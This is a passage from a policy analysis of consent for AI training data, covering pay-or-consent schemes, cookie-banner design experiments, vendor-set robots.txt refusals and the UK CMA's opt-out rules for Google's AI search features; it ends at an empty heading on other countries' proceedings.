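The right to object does protect some people whom consent tends to miss. The woman's brother never opened an account, and OpenAI has no practical way to ask him about the email she pasted. If the law required consent from everyone mentioned in a chat, the company would have to leave the email out, but in practice a company would probably treat his sister's consent as enough. If the company relies on legitimate interests instead, it has to consider his interests before it trains, and he can object himself.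 But he can't object until he finds out that the email is there, so the balancing test is more useful to him than the right to object.

Balancing a company's interests against its users' also protects people who agree to things too easily. Consent can authorise a use that is bad for the person who gave it, but a company that relies on legitimate interests has to justify the training even for users who wouldn't mind. The company does the weighing itself, so this protection depends on how well regulators check its reasoning.

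Requiring consent is much better than a right to object for people who don't notice the request, and timing makes the difference larger. An objection after training comes too late to change the finished model, and ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right "largely theoretical" at that point. Withdrawing consent has the same limit, but a person who was asked first had a chance to say no before training began. Meta's users had some weeks to object before it started training on their old posts. Someone who starts using a chatbot today gets no such period unless the company chooses to provide one.

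The biggest gap is that the GDPR has no counterpart to Article 7(4) for people who object. A company that closed objectors' accounts would risk breaking the GDPR's general duties to act fairly and to make rights easy to use, and regulators could count the closures against it in the balancing test, but the user would have no presumption in her favor. Google's "Keep activity" switch is an example. Turning it off disconnects the user's mailbox, and because Google doesn't rely on consent for training on typed chats, it doesn't have to prove that she could refuse without detriment.

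## Paying to refuse, and giving data for cheaper access to a model

A company that relies on consent can't simply shut out people who refuse, but it may be able to charge them. In the Facebook case, the CJEU allowed for an "appropriate fee" where one is necessary. People then either agree and use the service free or refuse and pay. This is a form of mixed bundling, which regulators call "consent or pay" and critics call "pay or okay". Most of the evidence on it comes from advertising, because ChatGPT and Claude let people refuse training without paying. But an AI company that had to ask for consent could easily adopt the same scheme.

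### Meta's subscription

In November 2023, Meta told Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to let it use their data for personalised ads or pay for a version without ads. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 in the phone apps. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, describes the scheme as mainly a response to the Digital Markets Act.

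The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg data protection regulators asked the European Data Protection Board when "consent or pay" schemes produce valid consent. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) covers only behavioural advertising on large online platforms. According to Hunton's *EDPB Issues Opinion on Pay or Consent Models*, the Board thought that a platform offering only consent or a fee would usually fail to get valid consent. It wanted platforms to consider a third option, a free version with ads that don't depend on tracking. It also warned against a fee that would "effectively inhibit" a free choice, in wording that the EDPB (2024) corrected that October. The advertising industry group Alliance Digitale objected in its *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024), calling the Board's position on reasonable prices unfounded and arguing that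 a near-obligation to offer the third option interferes with companies' business models.

In November 2024, Meta cut the subscription price by 40%, to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 on phones (Meta, 2025). It also let people who chose ads pick "less personalised" ones for free.

The European Commission ruled on the original scheme in April 2025 and fined Meta €200 million. The Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) says Meta didn't offer users an otherwise equivalent version that used less of their data, and didn't let them freely consent to having their data combined. Taylor Wessing's *Meta's pay or OK dilemma* adds that the Commission considered the fees too high for a meaningful choice. The ruling covers only March to November 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, and Meta has appealed.

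Since January 2026, Meta has been rolling out new screens on which, according to Meta (2026), anyone who chooses ads must now choose between personalised and less personalised ones. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) "acknowledges" this undertaking and describes it as the first such choice on Meta's networks, although the less personalised option had nominally existed for a year. BEUC's explanation is that the old screens told people they were "all set" before they reached that option.

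Meta told investors that it had "aligned" with the Commission, a more favourable description than the Commission gave. In May 2026 the Commission still planned to collect evidence on how the new screens worked, so it had tolerated the new model without approving it. BEUC thinks the model still breaks the law. The less personalised option appears only after people have chosen ads, and the personalised one is probably preselected for most users. People who choose less personalised ads also get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing, and BEUC points out that having less data about people doesn't make these breaks necessary.

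Several national regulators have been somewhat easier on news publishers, signalling that they accept paid alternatives to tracking at a reasonable price. But in August 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against *Der Standard*, the newspaper that pioneered pay-or-consent in 2018 (Euronews, 2025). Its readers couldn't consent to some purposes and refuse others, and the newspaper argued that such choices weren't feasible under pay-or-consent. According to noyb, the court allowed an appeal because the issue is new. If the ruling stands, a chatbot company that charges a fair fee could still fail to get valid consent by using one button to ask for both training and advertising.

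The largest platforms may face a stricter consent rule for AI. Draft EU guidelines from October 2025 would require gatekeepers to get separate consent before combining data across services, including for AI training, according to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*. This is hard to reconcile with the Cologne court's view that Meta wasn't combining data when it pooled posts for training.

### How many people pay

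Hardly anyone pays to refuse tracking. *Paying for Privacy* (Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera, 2024) uses browsing records from one of Germany's ten largest national news sites, where readers could accept tracking or pay about €4.25 a month before tax, which also removed the ads. The records cover 517 days, starting 52 days after the site introduced the scheme. On the last day, 99.06% of the users who had made a choice had accepted tracking. They accounted for a smaller share of page views, 97.78%, because paying readers viewed more pages.

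These figures exclude people who saw the banner and left. To see whether many did, the researchers compared page views at seven German news publishers in the six weeks before and after each introduced its scheme. Page views fell by an estimated 0.7%, plus or minus about four percentage points, which rules out a mass departure but not a small loss.

Fewer people agree when refusing is free. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues cite acceptance rates of 70% to 80% for ordinary cookie banners, so charging people to refuse seems to raise acceptance by about 19 to 29 percentage points. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the design of cookie banners in a field experiment and found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time when the design didn't push them. The increase from a fee may therefore be larger when compared with a neutral design.

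noyb often quotes a rate of 99.9%, which Max Schrems compares to a North Korean election. But a high rate doesn't prove that people were forced, since nearly everyone would also choose a free newspaper over an identical one that cost €4.25. The study that noyb commissioned is more informative. According to noyb's *'Pay or Okay' study* (2025), about two in ten participants agreed with companies collecting and analysing their data when asked openly. About nine in ten consented when the only alternative was to pay. When they could also choose ads without tracking, seven in ten chose that. Nobody paid real money, and noyb campaigns against these schemes, but the nine-in-ten result is close to what the German site recorded. Most of the people who consent under such a scheme seem to be refusing the fee, and many of them would refuse tracking too if they could.

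How a company frames the price also affects whether people give up their data. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave some shoppers an anonymous $10 gift card, which they could swap for a $12 card that linked their purchases to their names. About half kept the anonymous card. Other shoppers started with the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one, but only about one in ten did. Privacy cost $2 in both cases. So we should expect more people to keep their data if a company offers them money for it than if it charges them the same amount to refuse.

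### What AI companies give for data

OpenAI and Anthropic train on individual subscribers' chats on the same terms as free users' chats, so paying for an ordinary subscription buys more usage and better models but no extra privacy. Both companies exclude business customers' chats from training by default, so people who use a chatbot through their employer's business account are the most likely to get that privacy without asking for it.

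The exchange of data for money is much more explicit among software developers. Their programs send requests to a model through an interface called an API, and they usually pay for the amount of text processed. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API let it use what developers sent through the free tier to improve its products, including its models, and let human reviewers read it. Google advised developers not to send confidential or personal information through that tier. On the paid tier, it didn't use prompts or replies to improve its products. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, however, it applied the paid tier's data terms to free use as well, which suggests that it can afford to run the free tier without the data, at least in some markets.

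OpenAI doesn't train on API traffic by default, but in 2025 it offered eligible developers free daily tokens if they agreed to share their traffic. Larger customers could get up to a million free tokens a day on its big models.

| Access | Training on the customer's data | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro | On by default | Nothing, if the user finds the switch |
| Business plans from OpenAI and Anthropic | Off by default | Nothing |
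| Gemini API, free tier, outside Europe (2025) | Allowed | The price of the paid tier |
| OpenAI API with free tokens (2025) | Only if the developer agrees | The free tokens |

Of these arrangements, OpenAI's is the best evidence of real agreement. If a developer does nothing, she pays the normal price and her data isn't used for training. If she agrees to share her data, she gets a stated number of free tokens, which she can weigh against the risk. She is also usually a professional who knows what training is.

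A developer who accepts free tokens in exchange for data is often giving away other people's data. If her app helps tenants understand their leases, she saves money and the tenants' leases go to OpenAI for training. OpenAI can require her to tell her users, but they get no say in the price and may get none of the savings. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) suggests that people will give away others' data for a small reward. MIT students who were asked for their friends' email addresses gave fewer fake ones when the researchers offered them a pizza to share.

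### How large a fee is fair

One standard is to set the fee for refusing at what the company loses as a result. Activists at noyb favour this, and it fits the three-user example, where the most informative fee was what the data is worth to the company.

News publishers charge far more than that. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues estimated that a large German publisher earned an average of 24 cents a month in advertising from each regular reader it could track. Among the European publishers they studied, an ad-free subscription without tracking cost an average of €3.24, more than 13 times as much. The advertising data covers only two publishers from 2014 to 2016, and it counts cookies, so someone who reads on a phone and a laptop counts twice. Paying readers also view about two and a half times as many pages as other readers. But multiplying the 24 cents by 2.5 and then doubling it still gives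 only about €1.20.

They also estimate what publishers gain from the scheme, using an imagined site with a million users, 80% of whom would accept tracking on an ordinary banner. Replacing the banner with a choice between tracking and paying raises monthly revenue from €232,000 to €270,000, or 16.4%. They attribute the increase to tracking more users, but on their own numbers the 190,000 people who switch from refusing to accepting bring in only an extra €7,600, or 4 cents each. The remaining €30,400 comes from the 10,000 people who pay. This split depends on their assumption that ads earn 18% less without tracking. Other studies put the loss anywhere from 6% to 52%, but even at 52%, the paying readers account for more than half of the gain. Publishers defend the scheme as a way to fund free news, but in this example it takes free refusal away from 190,000 people for a fairly small sum.

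A similar estimate is possible for AI, though it is much rougher. In 2025, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million tokens that its GPT-4o model read and $10 per million that it wrote. A developer who used a million free tokens every day therefore saved between $75 and $300 a month in return for her data. At the same rate, someone who exchanged 100,000 tokens a month with a chatbot, about 75,000 words, would be giving data worth between 25 cents and a dollar. This estimate may be too high, because free tokens cost OpenAI less than their list price and also attract customers, or too low, if personal chats teach a model more than developers' traffic does. Still, it suggests that most of a €10 monthly fee to keep someone's chats out of training would be for something other than the lost data.

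Alliance Digitale has a point that companies don't normally have to justify their prices by what they lose. A very small fee would also be impractical, since processing a card payment can cost more than 24 cents. Nearly a fifth of the publishers in *Paying for Privacy* had joined schemes where one payment covers several sites, which partly solves this problem. But if collecting a fair fee costs too much, a company can let people refuse for free.

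### Whether paying ends the use

A fee is a real alternative only if paying stops the data use. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues bought the paid option from all 26 publishers in their sample and counted the third-party trackers on each site. Paying reduced the number of trackers by 87% on average, but only one publisher removed them all. Most publishers also required paying readers to create an account, and none accepted anonymous payment, so people had to identify themselves to reduce tracking.

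Meta's subscription stops the company from using subscribers' data for ads, but Meta can still use that data to choose which posts they see. Subscribers who want to keep their public posts out of Meta's AI models still have to object separately or make their profiles private.

Paying can't undo past training, so someone who upgrades after a year on a free tier protects only what she writes afterwards. An honest company would state this next to the price, along with whether it can still train on chats she gives feedback on or that go through safety review.

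### More choice, or privacy for those who can afford it

The best argument for fees is that they add an option. People can keep the free deal or pay to get out of it. Forbidding the fee might lead the company to charge everyone, which would hurt the poorest people most. On this view, refusing to sell privacy because some people can't afford it is like refusing to sell train tickets for the same reason.

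This is right if the alternative is a service that forces everyone to hand over data, but wrong if people could already refuse for free, because then the fee takes an option away. Meta's subscription gave Europeans a way out of personalised ads that many of them hadn't had. In France, by contrast, eight publishers introduced fees around the time in 2021 when the regulator's new cookie guidelines took full effect. If they had kept ordinary banners, they would have had to make refusing easy. A law that requires AI companies to ask for consent but doesn't regulate the price of refusing could lead those that now offer a free switch in their chatbots to start charging.

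Critics reply that a fee reserves a right for people who can afford it. noyb distinguishes between paying for a service, such as films on Netflix, and paying to keep a right that the law already gives you. That distinction is harder to draw for a free service, which still needs funding and earns less from users who refuse tracking. It is more convincing where personal data brings in little of the service's revenue. noyb's *Pay or Okay Report 2025* (2025) puts the share of newspaper and magazine revenue that comes from advertising based on personal data at 5% or less.

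The worry about inequality is harder to dismiss. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues think their results support it, because people who care about privacy will have to keep to a few publishers to limit their spending. A fee that a lawyer would barely notice can be enough to make a student consent. Small fees also add up. Facebook and Instagram together cost €9.99 a month on the web, or about €120 a year, and someone who paid the average €3.24 at each of 20 news sites would spend about €65 a month. Very few people could afford to refuse everywhere, even if a regulator examining one company at a time found each fee reasonable.

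Discounts for sharing data have the same problem, since a student building her first app needs the free tier more than a bank does. They are still better than fees for refusing. The gift-card experiment suggests that more people would keep their data private under a discount than under a fee, and someone who ignores the discount loses nothing she already had.

For chatbot training, the case for charging people to refuse is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic already let free users refuse without paying, so a company that wanted to start charging would have to explain why it needs the money. If its reason is that too many people would refuse once the question was clear, it would in effect be admitting that the current defaults collect data from people who would rather not give it.

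## What people choose when the request is preset, hidden or asked separately

The number of users who turn AI training off depends partly on whether it is on by default and how easy the switch is to find, so it doesn't measure how many would rather keep their chats out of training. Researchers have measured these effects most carefully on cookie notices, the pop-ups that ask whether a website and its partners may track a visitor. People see cookie notices constantly but may never come across a chatbot's training switch, so the percentages don't apply directly to AI training. However, AI companies use the same preset switches and prominent buttons.

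### The same question on one German website

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the consent notice that 82,890 visitors saw on a German shopping site between November 2018 and March 2019. In one of their three experiments, about 36,500 visitors each saw one of nine versions. Some versions had an "Accept" and a "Decline" button, while others had a box to tick for each category, such as analytics or marketing. The table shows how many of those who answered accepted everything. The two-button figures come from a later review of the experiment, *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024).

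| Notice | Accepted everything |
|---|---|
| Category boxes, all ticked in advance | 84% |
| Two buttons, "Accept" highlighted | about 79% |
| Two buttons that look the same | about 72% |
| Category boxes, none ticked | 0.2% |

With empty boxes, two people out of 1,239 accepted everything. The figures for the boxes leave out people who chose only some categories, and many visitors ignored the notice altogether. Cookiebot, a company that supplies notices to other websites, shared records of about three million decisions that show a similar gap, with 99% accepting when the boxes came ticked and 6% when they came empty. This wasn't an experiment, because Cookiebot's customers chose their own designs.

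On the same site, most people who answered a plain two-button question accepted, so 0.2% is not the true level of agreement, and manipulation alone doesn't explain the higher rates. Many people probably submitted the notice just to make it go away, whether its boxes were empty or ticked.

Even the plain question left some visitors thinking they had to agree. When Utz and colleagues asked visitors what would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 of the 94 who answered said, incorrectly, that they would lose access to the site. Anyone who believes this faces the same choice as someone whose access really does depend on agreeing. Only 110 visitors completed the survey, so the exact share is uncertain.

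### Hiding one of the answers

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020), 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they normally visited. Each person responded to eight pop-up designs four times each. Moving "Reject all" off the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes or the companies involved on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The participants were mostly students, their average age was 26, and the researchers recruited them mainly through a computer science mailing list.

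In a newer experiment with a much larger sample, Farronato and colleagues showed six banner designs to 563 Americans, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. On a neutral banner, 61% to 65% accepted everything. Hiding the reject option raised acceptance by only 5 to 8 points, much less than in the 2020 study. Hiding the accept option lowered it by 43 to 46 points, to under 20%. Varying the colour or order of the buttons changed acceptance by less than 4 points. Hiding an option still affects what people choose, but the 2020 study probably overstates how many people accept because the reject option is hidden.

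During ordinary browsing, the same participants closed 22% of neutral banners without choosing. About half of the participants (52%) thought that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. A company that counts closing the banner as agreement therefore includes some people who thought they had refused.

People may also carry habits from one request to the next. Bielova and colleagues ran an experiment for the French data protection regulator in which 3,947 people visited three mock shopping sites. The first two sites showed each person one of six cookie banner designs, and the third showed everyone the same neutral banner. The earlier design affected what people chose on the third site. Farronato and colleagues saw no such carry-over in their pilot tests, so this finding needs more support. If it holds, people's answers to even a neutral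 question about AI training would partly reflect habits formed by years of cookie notices.

Nouwens and colleagues also showed participants a summary of their answers and asked whether it matched their ideal settings. Eleven disagreed to some degree, and another 11 only somewhat agreed. Some blamed the design, some wanted to reach the site quickly, and some didn't know what their ideal settings were. It may be impossible to find the "real" preferences of that last group, apart from the design's influence, because they may not have formed any yet.

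These results suggest that few people will turn off ChatGPT's training switch, whether or not they want their chats used for training. In the 2020 experiment, 93% of interactions never got past the first page of a pop-up, and ChatGPT users have to find the switch in their settings. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up showed people the choice, but the toggle was preset to "On", so a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that users wanted to contribute their chats.

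### Refusals that a platform wrote

Website owners face a similar choice about AI training, but some platforms preset the answer to no. EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible content for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use. Most reservations are lines in robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site automated crawlers may fetch.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, November 2026) reports on who writes these lines. The study starts from the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains recorded by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that is a major source of AI training data. In October 2026, Lawenda's crawler reached 3,445,751 of these sites and collected each one's robots.txt, the hidden labels on its home page and three other files that owners can use to address AI companies.

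A site counted as refusing if it blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site, carried a machine-readable line or label against AI training, or stated a refusal in ordinary words in one of the files. Lawenda didn't count sites that blocked every crawler, since they might have had other reasons. By this measure, 45,837 sites refused. The share ranged from 0.70% of the German sites to 3.82% of the Czech ones. Lawenda then sorted the refusals by who had probably written them.

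- A vendor default matches the template of a platform or hosting company that refuses training unless the site owner changes the setting.
- A vendor option matches a template in which the owner has to switch the refusal on.
- A shared file matches no known template but is identical on at least two refusing sites, which suggests a plugin or a copied list.
- An individual file is anything else.

Vendor defaults produced 78% of the Czech refusals and 71% of the Slovak ones, nearly all from Shoptet, which hosts online shops. Its presets allow search engines, state no preference on AI answers and forbid AI training. Archived copies show the preset line appearing on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and mid-September 2026, and thousands of shopkeepers surely didn't each make the same choice within a few weeks. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

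The preset matters as much for website owners as it does on cookie notices. When platforms switch the refusal on by default, 60% to 95% of their sites have it. When owners have to switch it on themselves, as with the settings offered by the web infrastructure company Cloudflare and the website builder Squarespace, at most 2.1% of sites do.

The three-quarters figure covers only sites that Common Crawl had recorded. A site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely gets into the archive, so the list leaves out many owners who refused deliberately. Lawenda checked this with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry, where vendor defaults made up only 30% of refusals and individual files 47%. But a blind check suggested that software had generated 43% of the individual files, so the share of refusals that owners wrote themselves is smaller than 47%.

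Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", a signal that an intermediary sets on behalf of its users. A shopkeeper who has never opened the Shoptet settings hasn't refused AI training in any ordinary sense, just as a ChatGPT user who has never opened the settings hasn't agreed to it. Only about 1% of the shops carry a line that permits every use. The other owners may like the default or may not know about it, and the files don't show which.

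A default refusal is still easier to defend than a default acceptance. Where a company needs permission, someone who says nothing hasn't given it, so a platform that records a "no" for her doesn't change her position. But under European copyright law, silence allows data mining. Shoptet's line therefore removes a freedom developers would otherwise have, and it's fair for them to ask who made that decision. The courts haven't settled whether a vendor's default counts as the rightholder's reservation. The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg has attributed an image agency's reservation to the photographer, but the agency held a licence to the pictures, and a shop's hosting company may not have one.

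### What the earlier audit measured

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was previously the standard reference on website refusals. It reports an audit of 14,000 domains that had supplied text to three widely used training datasets. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of text from sites whose robots.txt fully blocked at least one major AI or archive crawler rose from about 1% to 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%.

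Longpre and colleagues treated these files as evidence of what website administrators intended. That is probably right for a large newspaper, which has staff to make such decisions, but Lawenda's results show that it can be badly wrong for small sites on hosted platforms. The newer study also shows that lists built from Common Crawl undercount refusals. In the Slovak sample, 4.8% of the sites missing from the list refused, against 2.9% of those on it. This probably affected the 2024 audit less, since its datasets came from crawls that ended by mid-2023, before most of the blocking began. Neither correction undermines the audit's main finding that restrictions rose quickly.

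Both studies also leave out some refusals. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset of 12.8 billion image links with captions in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* They estimate that about 122 million of its English samples carry a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or its file data. In the part they studied most closely, 60% of the samples from the 50 biggest domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. So an AI company can't take a missing robots.txt line as permission. But the company hosting the images usually wrote the site's terms, so they may be as poor a guide to the photographer's wishes as Shoptet's line is to the shopkeeper's.

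### Asking users what they want

The main survey asking Meta users about AI training without a preset answer is in noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). The privacy group paid the Gallup Institute to question 1,000 Meta users in Germany after Meta started training on Europeans' public posts. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training (10% of men and 4% of women). About 27% hadn't heard of the plan. Meta had notified people, but only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notice, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email.

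noyb had a stake in the answer. Whether Meta can rely on legitimate interests depends partly on what users reasonably expect, and noyb was considering a class action that it thought could be worth about €137 billion. The question also favours a low number, since few people positively want a company to use their data for anything. Someone can dislike the idea and still not mind enough to object, or accept it in return for a free service. So it would be wrong to conclude that the other 93% would all refuse.

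Even so, the survey shows how poorly an opt-out can match people's wishes. People who haven't heard of the plan can't object to it. If every user who had heard of it objected, the 27% who hadn't would still be included, almost four times the share who wanted to be. Finding out later helps little, because an objection can't undo earlier training.

These wishes would be best compared with the number of users who actually objected, but noyb's announcement reports only wishes and awareness. noyb's earlier study looked at a different condition, paying to refuse tracking, and found that far more people consented than had said they agreed with it. But people who say they want privacy don't always act on it even when refusing is free and easy, and most people accepted on Farronato and colleagues' neutral banner. The 7% falls well short of showing that nobody would agree to training if a company asked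 properly.

### Which answers count as evidence

How much an answer reveals depends on whether the person had to do something to give it.

| How the company asks | What a yes shows | What a no shows |
|---|---|---|
| Switch preset to on | Very little, since she may not have seen it | She noticed and objected |
| Switch preset to off | She noticed and agreed | Very little |
| Refusal hidden behind extra clicks | She accepted, or gave up looking | She cared enough to look |
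| Separate question with two equal buttons | She probably agrees, if she knows refusing is free | She probably refuses |
| A platform answers for her | The platform's policy | The platform's policy |

A separate question is the best of these designs. A yes shows that someone chose to allow training, but they may not have understood how hard it is to undo. Asking separately also doesn't reduce what people lose by refusing.

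A chatbot company could test how far its opt-out rate reflects users' wishes by showing all new users the training question, with the switch preset to on for a random half and off for the rest. If similar shares of both groups ended up allowing training, the company could reasonably say that its users had chosen. If the shares differed as much as they did between the two sets of boxes on the German shopping site, the opt-out rate would mainly reflect the preset.

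## Search visibility tied to AI use of publishers' pages

A website owner can keep out most AI companies' crawlers with a few lines in robots.txt without affecting her place in Google's search results. Refusing Google itself used to remove her from those results, because Google collects pages for both search and its AI answers with the same crawler, Googlebot. The tying product here is a place in Google's results, and the tied product is the use of her pages in AI. Most publishers get many of their readers through Google, so few were in a position to refuse.

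### One crawler, two uses

Googlebot fetches a page, and Google stores its contents in an index. When someone searches, Google ranks the indexed pages and lists links to them. Since 2024, it has also placed an AI Overview above the links for many searches. This is a summary that one of Google's Gemini models writes using pages from the index. AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot, draws on the same pages.

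Suppose a small site explains how to descale a kettle and earns money from advertising. The owner has always let Google copy the page because Google sent readers in return. Now a searcher can learn the method from Google's AI Overview without visiting the site. The owner hasn't agreed to anything new, but she gets fewer readers in return for the same permission.

Some publishers told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that they had only ever agreed to let Google display their pages in search results and link to them, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Dougherty's account of consent supports their complaint. When a publisher let a search engine list her page in 2015, nothing suggested that she was also letting it write a substitute for the page. She has kept letting Googlebot crawl the page since 2024, but this is poor evidence of a new permission,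 because blocking it would have removed the page from search.

### What Google's controls cover

Google offered publishers some ways to refuse AI use of their pages before 2026, but each had a serious drawback. Google-Extended, a line that publishers can add to robots.txt, keeps pages from being used to train Google's AI models but doesn't keep them out of AI Overviews, according to Digital Applied (2026). The nosnippet tag keeps a page's text out of AI answers, but it also removes the preview that helps searchers decide whether to click the page's ordinary link.

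In June 2026 Google began testing a switch in Search Console, its free tool for site owners. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* explains that the switch lets a site stay out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover, Google's mobile news feed, and that Google won't use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* reported that the switch took effect on 17 June, at first only for British sites. Google extended it worldwide on 31 August.

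| Control | What it stops | What it costs or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | All new use of the site's pages from Googlebot | The site's place in search |
| The nosnippet tag | AI answers in search | The preview under the ordinary link |
| Google-Extended | Training, and grounding in products outside search | AI Overviews and AI Mode continue |
| The 2026 switch | AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI summaries in Discover | Links inside those answers; training and the Gemini app continue |

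9to5Google noted that the switch doesn't cover the Gemini app, so a publisher who wants to avoid Google's AI entirely has to use both the switch and Google-Extended. By default, every site is included unless its owner excludes it, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Given what Lawenda found about presets on hosted websites, we should expect many small sites to stay in because nobody has opened the settings.

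### The British requirement

Google built the switch under regulatory pressure. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which means substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. The status doesn't imply that Google has broken the law, but it allows the CMA to set rules for its conduct. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, those rules can include a ban on requiring or incentivising people to use one of a company's services alongside another. The CMA proposed such a rule for Google in January 2026. Google announced in March that it was developing a way to opt out, and the CMA imposed the final rule on 3 June.

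This is a much shorter route than the European Commission took over Windows and its media player. The CMA had to show that the rule was proportionate, but not that Google had shut out a competitor. Its power also covers more than tying, since a company can incentivise people by offering a reward as well as by threatening to withhold something.

Google must now let publishers refuse the use of pages collected by Googlebot in training, fine-tuning and grounding, both for search and for its other AI products. For grounding in search, publishers must be able to refuse for a single page or directory as well as a whole site. Google may not respond to a refusal by ranking the publisher lower or displaying the publisher's ordinary search results differently. It also may not get around a refusal by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site.

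Publishers anywhere in the world benefit, but only where Google uses their pages in answers for people in the UK. A publisher might fear that Google would respond to a refusal in the UK by ranking its pages lower in other countries, so the CMA added a provision against that.

Publishers also need to know what they would lose by refusing AI use of their pages. Google must therefore tell them how often its AI features show links to them and how often people click those links, and must label the visits that come from those features. It must also credit its sources clearly in AI answers.

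The CMA's decision sets two deadlines for Google. Most duties took effect after six months, on 3 December 2026, and only the page-level controls have nine months, until 3 March 2027. The CMA's press release instead gives Google nine months to make all the changes.

### Google's objections

Google resisted page-level controls, arguing that it would have to crawl sites constantly to keep up with publishers' choices, which would be costly for both it and publishers, and that users would get an inconsistent service. The CMA saw no evidence that more crawling would be necessary and pointed out that Google already lets publishers control other things page by page. Google then conceded that page-level controls were feasible if it had nine months to build them.

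The CMA has good reason to insist on page-level controls. Many sites have some pages they need to keep in AI answers and others they could remove. If the only choice covers the whole site, such a publisher will leave everything in. With page-level controls, a newspaper could withhold its investigations and leave its weather reports in. According to Google's help page, site owners can already do this in part, by setting the switch separately for a section of the site registered in Google's Search Console.

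The CMA originally left fine-tuning out of the rules for search. Publishers objected that Google could then stop grounding answers on a page but still fine-tune the answering model on it, and get much of the benefit. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic. It also said that it used the same models to rank pages, so leaving a publisher's pages out of fine-tuning could make the models worse at judging those pages' relevance.

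If that argument is true, it should worry publishers, because a publisher that refused AI use could rank lower in ordinary results simply because of how Google had built its systems, without any penalty. Some publishers told the CMA that the ranking and answering systems were already separate. The CMA thought Google could limit the risk and added fine-tuning to the requirement. Google later said it didn't expect to need an extra control to comply, which makes its original objection look overstated.

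Google also used a version of the free-rider argument when it objected to separate controls for training and grounding outside search. It warned that publishers would accept grounding to keep their traffic but refuse the training that makes the products possible. The CMA left Google's single control for those uses in place.

### What the CMA declined to require

Several publishers wanted the option to leave AI Mode but stay in AI Overviews. They feared that Google would bundle the two, forcing any publisher who needs the prominent position of AI Overviews to accept everything else. Google answered that search is one integrated product and that people move between the features in a single session. The CMA accepted that separate controls could work but thought they would be more onerous, and that too many controls would make it harder for publishers to choose well. It had seen no evidence that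 separate controls were needed to achieve its aim.

I would put more weight on the publishers' fear than the CMA did.

 A single switch for every AI feature is itself a small bundle, and it grows each time Google adds a feature to it.

The CMA also didn't make Google remove pages from models it had already trained. Google said this wasn't feasible, which is plausible because training is hard to undo. A publisher who refuses today therefore protects only pages Google hasn't yet used.

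Open datasets are another gap, because Google can't pay someone to crawl a site that has refused but can use a copy of the same pages in a public collection. Many publishers objected that the legality of some of these collections is contested. The CMA replied that they are by nature available to anyone. That reply makes sense if the aim is to stop Google from exploiting its position in search, since rivals can download the same files, but it is less convincing to a publisher who refused and still finds her article in the training data.

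Some publishers asked for an opt-in, which would require Google to get their explicit consent before using their pages for AI. The CMA treated its rule as separate from the British government's work on copyright and kept the opt-out. It also postponed rules on fair payment, but said it would bring that work forward if necessary.

### Separate crawlers

Many publishers preferred that Google use one crawler for search and another for AI. Publishers could then block the AI crawler in robots.txt, as they can with other companies' crawlers, and see in their server logs when each one visited. With a switch in Search Console, they have to trust Google to honour their choice after it has collected their pages.

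The CMA considered the two remedies comparably effective. It doubted that separate crawlers would remove the need for trust, since Google could still pass pages internally from its search systems to its AI systems, and regulators would have to monitor the company either way. That is a fair reply, but a publisher is still in a stronger position if it never hands over a page for AI use than if it does so with a condition attached.

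The CMA based its decision on the cost of a separate crawler. Google called separation an extreme structural remedy that would disrupt search. Publishers such as the Guardian's owner answered that a second crawler wouldn't materially increase the load on their servers, and others noted that Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA replied that small costs for each site add up across the whole web, and that Google's other crawlers do too little crawling to be a useful comparison. Googlebot made up about half of all web crawling in May 2025, against 3.3% for Google's image crawler and 4.3% for the rest of its crawlers.

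The CMA relied partly on Google's own cost estimates, which some publishers distrusted. Microsoft also told the CMA that separating crawlers would be disproportionate, although a publishers' association noted that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate ones. Their example shows that separation is technically possible, but not what it would cost a company that crawls as much as Google.

### Proceedings in other countries

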